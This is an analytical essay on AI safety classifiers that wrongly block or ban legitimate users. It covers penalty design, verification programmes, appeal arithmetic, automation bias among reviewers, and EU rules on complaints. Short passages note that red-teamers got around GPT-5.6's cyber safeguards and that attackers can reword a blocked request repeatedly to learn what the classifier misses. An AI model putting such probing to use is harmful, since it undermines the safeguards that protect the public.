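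The current version of the help page no longer mentions checks on whole accounts. OpenAI may have dropped them or only shortened the explanation. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) summarised user reports that one flag could affect later, unrelated conversations and that logging out did not clear it. OpenAI's API rules still allow it to withdraw access from whole organisations. OpenAI has therefore added request-level blocking but kept account-level penalties, and it publishes no figures showing which it uses "in most cases".

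### The price of milder penalties

Replacing bans with blocks helps ordinary customers most. A specialist who makes 1,000 harmless requests a month, 4% of which the classifier flags, would still get 40 blocks. If each block takes five minutes to deal with, that is more than three hours a month. At the same rate, an agent making 83 calls in a session would have only a 3% chance of finishing without a block.

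*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* quotes a Codex user's complaint about GPT-5.6 that the classifiers interrupted legitimate defensive work and made the Codex app "operationally unusable". Another user described repeated interruptions during ordinary maintenance of files on their own computer. Interruptions like these may leave a service of little use to people even if it never bans them.

A blocked request can also cost money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the company charges for requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that are blocked before any output appears if the classifier flagged them for biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Cybersecurity blocks at that stage are free. If a classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text produced so far. A fallback answer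 costs extra, at the rate of the model that gives it.

Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which is a sensible way to limit the cost to innocent users. Charges also grow only in proportion to use, whereas the risk of a three-strike ban grows much faster at first. But a low average error rate does not help a virologist whose legitimate questions Anthropic blocks on purpose, because the virologist pays for every refusal. Each refusal can cost more when an agent resends a long conversation with every call.

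If a block has no further consequences, attackers can keep rewording a forbidden request and learn from each block which wording to avoid. OpenAI reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the GPT-5.6 cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers had a large advantage because OpenAI showed them the classifier's decisions and the monitor's reasoning in real time. An ordinary attacker learns much less from each block, but can make far more attempts if there is no account penalty.

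Extra checks on suspicious accounts are a reasonable compromise. They make repeated attempts slower and more likely to fail, while an innocent customer who triggers them can keep working.

### Who else loses access

The harm from a mistake also depends on how many people share the account. OpenAI warns that if a business sends all its users' requests through one API account without identifying each user, suspicious cyber activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily.

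A business can attach a code called a safety identifier to each user's requests, which allows OpenAI to restrict that user alone. OpenAI says it does so "after human review and warnings", so the identifier may lead to a fairer procedure as well as a narrower penalty. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises businesses to create the code by hashing a username or email address, which converts it into a string that does not directly reveal the original.

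Counting flags per user instead of per organisation can greatly reduce the number of innocent people who lose access. Suppose a business has 200 innocent users who each send 1,000 requests a month, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of those requests. The organisation gets about 100 false flags a month and, on average, reaches its third on the first day. If three flags cut off the organisation, all 200 people lose access. If the operator applies the three-flag limit to each user separately, about three people lose access in a month. OpenAI does not publish its limits, and a large organisation probably has a higher one, but no fixed limit for the whole organisation would suit both a business with 200 users and one with 50,000.

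Safety identifiers are optional, so a small developer who has never heard of them can lose an entire product because of one user. Developers also have to set them up separately for some parts of the API, including live voice sessions. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session code. That protects other visitors, but an abuser can probably get a new code by starting another session.

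One person's penalty can also spread across services. In November 2026, a developer posting as Noah wrote that Google had banned his account while he was trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, its AI coding app. Millions of people saw the post, according to Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026). Many developers concluded that if they used Google's Gemini models, they could lose their email, photos and access to every site they log into through Google.

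Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". It attributed the error to systems that look for hijacked accounts and said the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. Google said its standard response to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity is to warn the user first and then disable only that service.

If Google follows this policy, a false positive on a Gemini request should block the user only from Gemini. The policy does not cover suspected hijacking, where locking the whole account makes more sense because a thief with the password can reach everything in it. The best way to limit the damage of a mistaken lock is to let the owner back in quickly. Google said it was greatly expanding text-message verification so that more people could recover their accounts themselves.

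Another developer, Ed Andersen, described a mistake that spread from one service to the next. He said Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income, which led YouTube to suspend his channel from the programme that pays creators. Andersen did not say he had lost his whole Google account, although many people who shared the story assumed he had.

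Linking services so that a lock on one closes them all multiplies the expected harm. A customer might use ten services, each with a 0.1% chance a year of wrongly locking them out, and lose ten hours for each service closed. If each lock affects only its own service, the customer's expected loss is six minutes a year. If any lock closes all ten, the chance of losing each service is about ten times as high, and the expected loss rises to about an hour.

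Some developers responded by recommending a separate, disposable Google account for trying Gemini. That would limit their losses, but it might also make them look like banned users returning under new names.

### Warnings and second chances

A company can also make the first few penalties lighter than later ones, as Meta did on Facebook in February 2023. The old system had quickly imposed long penalties, including 30-day blocks on posting. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023) wrote that Meta would now typically start restricting accounts at the seventh violation, after warnings and explanations. It would still act immediately on serious violations such as terrorism or child exploitation, and could restrict posting in groups earlier. The Oversight Board (2023), which had pressed for the change, said people had long been concerned that Meta's penalties could be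 disproportionate and opaque.

Bickert, then Meta's head of content policy, acknowledged that enforcement mistakes had restricted some well-intentioned people. She also argued that the long blocks had sometimes helped bad actors stay on the site by making violation trends harder to spot. A user who is blocked from posting for a month adds no evidence of persistent violations during that time.

Her main evidence was that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. She took this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. That may be right, but the figure has no comparison group of people who received a strike without a warning. The figure would also be high if many of the strikes were mistakes. In the invented service, an innocent customer who sends 100 requests a month has a 90% chance of getting no flag in the next 60 days,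 with or without a warning. Both explanations support treating the first few strikes leniently.

Waiting until the seventh flag would greatly reduce wrongful penalties in the invented service, at least for moderate users. For an innocent customer making 1,000 requests a month, the chance of reaching the limit that month falls from 1.4% to about one in a million. At 10,000 requests, it falls only from 88% to 24%. The service would stop abusers after about 140 requests instead of 60, and each would get about one more harmful answer past the classifier. Specialists with a 4% flag rate would still reach seven flags in less than a week.

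In August 2024, Meta began letting Facebook users clear a first strike by completing a short training course, and it later extended the offer to its other platforms, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Users can take the course again after a year without another violation, but serious violations do not qualify.

Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) describes a course that lets users remove a strike by completing it. From 12 January to 10 April 2025, 7.1 million Facebook users opened a notice offering the course, 2.6 million started it, and more than 2.1 million finished and had the strike removed. Among those who answered a survey, nearly half said they had not known the rule, and more than 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post.

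The 35% is not an estimate of Meta's error rate, because some rule-breakers will claim that Meta misunderstood them and some innocent users will appeal instead of taking the course. But the course helps innocent users even if Meta never discovers its mistake. In the invented service, removing one strike from everyone would have the same effect as raising the limit from three flags to four, which cuts the risk at 1,000 requests a month from 1.4% to 0.18%.

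Innocent users must still sit through a course about a rule they did not break, and Meta may never learn that its classifier was wrong. Only about 30% of the users who opened the notice finished the course, so most of the others presumably kept their strike unless they appealed.

### What verification changes

Trusted access is meant to address the cause of many repeated errors. A classifier that reads only the text cannot easily tell a hired penetration tester from a criminal, since both may ask for the same exploit. Proof of identity and employment can add evidence that a second classifier reading the same text would miss.

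OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. It expected that, while it adjusted its monitors, they would affect some developers and security professionals. OpenAI later said that approved defenders using GPT-5.5 would get fewer classifier-triggered refusals when analysing malware or checking vulnerabilities, but that it would still block activities such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

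The programme is now part of Daybreak, a group of OpenAI security products with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as incident response, and Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
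| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with some exceptions | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent security researcher who passes every check still gets the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. Approved users also have to turn on the looser safeguards, and those who forget see the same refusals as before.

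Anthropic has a similar gap. Its Cyber Verification Program lets organisations use Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions, but does not yet include the more capable Opus 5.5. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research and development. OpenAI's equivalent biology programme is also for vetted organisations.

Holding back the newest models is defensible because trusting the wrong person is also a mistake, and it does more harm when the model is more capable. But the policy leaves verified specialists exposed to false positives on the models they probably most want to use.

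The operator also needs to count flags differently for verified users. Suppose verification cuts a specialist's false-positive rate tenfold, from 4% to 0.4%. Over 1,000 requests, the specialist would still get four false flags on average and have a 76% chance of getting at least three. Bringing that chance below 1% would require cutting the rate about 90-fold. With a smaller reduction, the operator needs a higher limit or human review for verified users. OpenAI said when it launched the programme that members who frequently sought harmful help could still lose access, but it did not say whether ordinary flags count differently for them.

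### Who can't get verified

Individual applicants for Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. These requirements make it harder for a thief to take over an account that has looser safeguards. OpenAI also excludes people under 18 and those in some regions. Members of a ChatGPT Business workspace need the security key too, unless their organisation has its own approval. People with enterprise-managed accounts can't turn on the security setting that individual access requires.

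Approved organisations cannot extend their access to customers, so a company that sells a security tool built on an OpenAI model has to turn to a separate partner programme. The biology programmes offer little to a student or independent researcher who doesn't belong to an approved organisation.

Many people who are wrongly flagged do not work in security or biology. A hospital administrator who asks about ransomware once a year, or a developer whose project contains suspicious-looking names, has little reason to apply to the programme. OpenAI originally wanted "very few users" to need it, which is a better goal than asking everyone who is wrongly flagged to prove who they are.

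The verification system has also failed people who tried to use it. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* and Vaughan both note a Codex user's report that false flags had blocked the verification process. A technical error by OpenAI later removed Daybreak Blue access from an unstated number of approved people. OpenAI apologised but told them to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

It is unclear how long approval takes. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* mentioned reports of waits lasting weeks in July, while Vaughan wrote in August that approval typically took several business days. Approved users may still have requests blocked, and OpenAI asks them to contact support if a clearly defensive request fails. If OpenAI rejects an application, its support staff cannot overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

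## Appeals and human review

Verification does not help a customer the company has already penalised by mistake, so someone needs to review the case again. This review has its own error rates, since the reviewer can uphold a wrongful penalty or reverse a deserved one. It helps far more people when it happens before the penalty than after.

### How many wrongful penalties survive an appeal

Let a be the chance that a wrongly penalised user appeals, and r the chance that the appeal succeeds. The company corrects its mistake only if both happen, so the share of wrongful penalties that stay in force is:

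share surviving = 1 − a × r

If 20% of wrongly penalised users appeal and 70% of them succeed, the company corrects 14% of its wrongful penalties and leaves 86% in place. The 20% is an assumption, because nobody has published the appeal rate among wrongly penalised users. It lies between the appeal rates for all Anthropic bans (3.5%) and for Facebook terminations in the EU for reasons other than account integrity (about 40%).

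| Wrongly penalised users who appeal | 30% of appeals succeed | 70% succeed | All succeed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5% | 99% | 98% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% |

If 20% of wrongly penalised users appeal and reviewers reverse 70% of those penalties, 86% of wrongful penalties remain in place. Perfect reviewers would lower that share only to 80%, while getting half of wrongly penalised users to appeal would lower it to 65% with the same imperfect reviewers. A company that wants to correct more mistakes should therefore first make sure that users know they can appeal and can reach the form.

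Few people are likely to contest a single strike, because a warning has little immediate effect. If users appealed 5% of false strikes and won 70% of those appeals, 96.5% of false strikes would stay on the record and count towards the next penalty.

The formula also counts a late reversal as a full correction. A customer who wins an appeal after two months has probably already moved their work elsewhere, which was most of the harm from the ban.

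Appeals hardly change the share of bans that are deserved. In the invented service, at 1,000 requests per account, the three-strike rule bans 14,300 innocent accounts and 1,000 abusive ones. With the rates above, appeals would free about 2,000 of the innocent accounts. If 5% of the abusers also appealed and reviewers mistakenly reinstated a tenth of those, five would return. The share of deserved bans would rise from 6.5% to 7.5%.

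### Review before the penalty

Reviewing every account before a ban also covers people who would never appeal. If reviewers recognise 70% of the mistakes, 30% of the wrongful bans stand, compared with 86% when the same reviewers see only appeals. Doing both would leave 26% if reviewers also caught 70% of the mistakes on appeal. They may catch fewer, because the mistakes that get past the first review are the hard ones. If they caught only 20% of the appealed mistakes, 29% of the wrongful bans would stand.

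Reviewing accounts before banning them takes staff time and lets abusers keep their accounts while they wait. In the invented service, a two-day queue would let each abuser get about 0.9 more harmful answers past the classifier, roughly doubling the total before a ban. An operator can reduce this number by blocking more strictly during the wait.

The next table estimates that time for a million accounts that each send 1,000 requests a month. It assumes that reviewers clear 70% of innocent cases and uphold 90% of abusive ones. It also assumes that judging a whole account takes 15 minutes, judging a single flag takes two minutes, and a full-time reviewer spends 130 hours a month on cases.

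| What staff review | Cases a month | Hours | Reviewers | Wrongful bans left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Appeals only | 2,900 | 730 | 6 | 12,300 |
| Each account with three flags, judged as a whole | 15,300 | 3,800 | 29 | 4,300 |
| Every flag, before it becomes a strike | 503,000 | 16,800 | 129 | 500 |
| Flags one by one, but only on accounts with three | 48,000 | 1,600 | 12 | 500 |

Judging flags one by one works much better than giving one verdict on the account, because an innocent customer then loses the account only if reviewers wrongly uphold three flags. The chance of that for any three flags is 30% × 30% × 30%, or 2.7%. No ban is possible before the third flag, so reviewers can wait until then to read any of them, which gives the same protection as reading every flag for about a tenth of the work. Even at five minutes per flag, this would take only as many hours as whole-account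 review, with about a ninth of the wrongful bans.

This advantage disappears if the reviewer repeats the same mistake, so specialist cases need a reviewer who knows the field. Someone who misunderstands a toxicologist's first question will probably misunderstand the other two, which would bring the result close to the 4,300 from whole-account review.

At 15 minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would take about 99,500 hours, or 128 full-time reviewers over the six months. If Anthropic had 50 reviewers, each appeal would get less than six minutes. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans before they took effect would require about 3,650 reviewers. Many of those accounts may be obvious fakes that need only seconds, so a company could let those bans through without a full review and reserve its reviewers for established or paying customers.

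### Why reviewers uphold mistakes

The calculations assume that reviewers catch 70% of the errors. Reviewers who see that a system flagged an account may catch far fewer, because people tend to accept an automated judgement even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In an early experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid. Those with the aid sometimes followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted both their training and instruments they knew to be reliable.

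To measure automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they described as an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
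|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Reading mammograms differs from judging chat logs, so these rates are only a guide to how large the effect could be. If account reviewers corrected wrong flags as often as the very experienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions, 55% of wrongful bans would remain in place after a review beforehand and 91% would remain after an appeal. If reviewers corrected only 20%, as the inexperienced radiologists did, even reading flags one by one would leave about 7,900 wrongful bans, rather than 500, in the hypothetical service.

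In other research, participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report this result in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, based on three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. It suggests that an appeal reviewer might defer just as much to a colleague's earlier decision, in which case telling reviewers that a person made it would not help.

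An operator can reduce the problem by hiding the classifier's score and the strike count from reviewers and mixing in requests from unflagged accounts. Reviewers could then no longer assume that a case is probably bad because it reached them. The operator can also include cases whose answer it already knows and count how many the reviewers get right. About 100 known-innocent accounts would measure r to within about nine percentage points.

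Hiding the classifier's verdict from the reviewer doesn't help if the log lacks the information that would clear the user. A penetration tester's contract or a chemist's job title may appear nowhere in the conversation. The user could supply it, but only if the company says which request was flagged. Companies have a reason to be vague, since attackers can learn what to avoid from a detailed explanation. They could still name the rule and the date without revealing which words triggered the classifier, and an honest customer could usually work out which request was flagged.

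Heavy workloads make all this worse. A reviewer with six minutes has little time to read a long agent session and may choose a standard reply from a list. The company may also give the appeal to another model, which can help if its input includes evidence the first model didn't have, such as the user's explanation. If the second model had similar training and gets the same text, it will tend to repeat the error, and r could be close to zero.

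### Using one successful appeal to find others

Even good reviewers see only the cases that people appeal, but an operator can use those appeals to find other wrongful bans. Many false flags share a cause, such as a faulty update or the name of a connected database. If one cause leads to 20 wrongful bans and each person has a 14% chance of appealing and winning, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them succeeds. An operator that then rechecked every ban with the same cause could reverse all 20, while one that only answered the appeals would reverse about three.

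To do this, the operator must record the passage that produced each strike and the classifier version. The method works less well for rare errors. With five people affected, the chance that anyone wins an appeal falls to 53%, and a specialist whose unusual work is the only work affected gets no help from other people's appeals.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

A banned Claude user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Anthropic says its Safeguards team can then investigate why it disabled the account. The company warns that replies may be slower than usual after a recent launch, and it gives no deadline. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can click a button to request a review, while users who dispute a warning have to send an email. Banned users can delete their accounts and usually export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export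 depending on the violation.

The export reduces the harm of a mistaken ban even if the appeal fails. The log-in requirement makes it harder for strangers to appeal on someone's behalf, but it may shut out an owner if a thief has changed the password. Anthropic does not say whether a person decides each appeal or whether the user learns which requests counted against them.

In cases of possible violence, trained reviewers at OpenAI examine the case before the company imposes a penalty. They can decide that the user broke a rule, pass the case on for a more detailed review, or dismiss it. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts, so a mistake does more harm. Users can appeal, and OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", though the process should be just as ready to reverse it.

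Users can report a single blocked request with OpenAI's thumbs-down button. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks clearly harmless work, the user can contact support with the exact safety message, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. But OpenAI does not say that a successful complaint removes the flag from the account's record, so the user could still be closer to a ban.

In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, the user tanwe describes losing a ChatGPT account. Tanwe, a cybersecurity recruiter, says OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" because they had pasted in candidates' CVs that mentioned penetration testing and exploit development as past jobs. According to tanwe, OpenAI rejected the appeal and said it would consider no further requests. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these claims.

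The recruiter concluded that no human had read the appeal, because other users had quoted an identical sentence from their own rejections. That is weak evidence, since a person who has studied a case may still send a standard reply. The explanation of the ban is also a guess, though a plausible one, because a CV for that kind of job contains many of the words that trigger a cyber classifier. The recruiter offered to send the prompts along with job advertisements and hiring records. The classifier had processed only the prompts, so the other documents would give a reviewer new evidence that might settle the matter. Someone on the forum, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, moved the case to a support ticket and closed the thread, so the outcome is not public.

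### Meta and the Toronto user

Software sometimes handles the user's complaint as well. According to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. She could reach only Meta's AI chatbots, which could not resolve the problem.

SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) gives further details from CBC News. Ault spent about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of pressing the button, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not let her appeal again. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She then paid US$14.99 for a Meta Verified subscription, expecting human support, but got another chatbot. It closed her ticket because she had reached her limit of support interactions.

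Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake. Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her account, because she found suspicious log-in attempts shortly before she lost it. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* attributes the closing of her case to Meta's AI. The speed makes that likely, but Meta has not confirmed it. Whether or not AI closed the case, Ault did everything an innocent user could do to raise a, and it made no difference because r was close to zero. She also could not have offered relevant evidence, because she did not know which rule she had supposedly broken.

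Some people have got their accounts back by going to the press. Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, lost an Instagram business account after posting a video of herself with her daughter. According to SmarterArticles, Meta refused her appeal but restored the account and apologised after ABC News asked about it. CTV News describes two more people whose accounts Meta reinstated only after the BBC contacted its press office, and The Canadian Press mentions others whom The New York Times profiled.

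These reversals show that Meta's appeal process had missed errors that the company recognised as soon as someone looked properly, but they don't show how often its appeals fail. In July, Oversight Board member Michael McConnell wrote that people with disabled accounts often cannot appeal, or find the mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable", as quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

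### The European rules on reasons and complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act covers several of the points where these appeals went wrong. When a hosting service, meaning one that stores material for its users, suspends an account over something the user provided, Article 17 requires it to state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how the user can contest the decision. The single sentence Ault received would probably not meet this requirement.

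Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which the platform may not take "solely on the basis of automated means". A chatbot therefore could not lawfully refuse a complaint on its own. But the article does not specify how closely staff must review each complaint, so a company could try to comply by having an employee approve a model's recommendations in bulk. The mammography experiment shows that having a person involved can make little difference.

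If the complaint fails, users can turn to an outside body under Article 21. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine certified organisations. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform bears all the fees if the user wins. The decisions are not binding, but both sides must engage in good faith.

### What the outside bodies have achieved

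*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the first results. Some of them work for User Rights, one of the certified bodies, and so have an interest in presenting the system as useful. In 2025, User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings, including cases the platform lost by default because it supplied no content. In cases where User Rights could examine the substance, the rate was 72.1%.

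The other results are lower, including Appeals Centre Europe's 59% overall and 35% for account suspensions. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports Commission figures showing that outside bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of resolved disputes, from more than 1,800 cases about major platforms. The bodies take different kinds of cases, so these percentages are not directly comparable.

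Winning an appeal often doesn't change what the platform does. User Rights found that TikTok ended up handling content as it had recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. These figures include cases in which User Rights had agreed with the platform. Of the people who complained about TikTok, 69% eventually got what they wanted, compared with 53% for LinkedIn and fewer than 7% for Meta. Appeals Centre Europe does not get consistent reports on whether platforms follow its decisions.

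Under the survival formula, outside bodies can directly correct few wrongful penalties. Suppose 10% of the wrongly penalised users who lose an internal appeal go to an outside body, which sides with 60% of them. If the platform complied with 13% of those decisions, about one in 2,100 wrongly penalised users would have their penalty corrected this way, compared with one in 310 at 90% compliance. Outside bodies can help more users by publishing patterns of error that a platform then fixes for everybody, much as an operator can use one successful appeal to find other wrongful penalties.

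Platforms can also reverse their own decisions after seeing a user's explanation, before any outside body has ruled. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

The bodies are slow and don't hear disputes about some serious mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, so a month-long suspension would normally end before it decides. It doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so people in Archer's position can't use it to contest perhaps the most damaging accusation a platform can make. Hungary's dispute body has also rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after a hack.

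### Appeals against AI companies

None of the nine bodies lists an AI service among the platforms it covers, though a few have broad remits. Hungary's body handles all types of dispute, but only in Hungarian. Platform Control, in Germany, was due to cover every very large online platform from May 2026. That does not include ChatGPT, because the European Commission classed it in August as a very large online search engine, with additional duties that apply by January 2027.

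The Commission's classification of ChatGPT as a search engine matters because Articles 20 and 21, like Article 23 on suspensions, apply to online platforms. Classifying it as a platform might have given banned users a right to a human decision. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives a reason for the Commission's choice. Platform law protects companies from liability for material that other people upload, so calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that a model's answers are someone else's content and could have protected OpenAI from liability for them.

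The designation does not separate ChatGPT's search function from its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. An account ban removes both functions, but the new status does not give the user a formal complaint procedure. Claude users are in a similar position, since Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to fall under the Act.

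Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the regulation allows such decisions under a contract, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. Unlike the platform rules, Article 22 applies to any company that processes personal data, including AI companies.

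In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the GDPR's Article 22 on automated decisions to Uber drivers whose accounts had been deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement to be little more than symbolic. A banned AI customer could argue the same about a reviewer who only confirms flags. The customer would first have to show that losing the account had a significant effect, which would be easier for a freelance developer who depends on it for income than for someone who used it to plan holidays.
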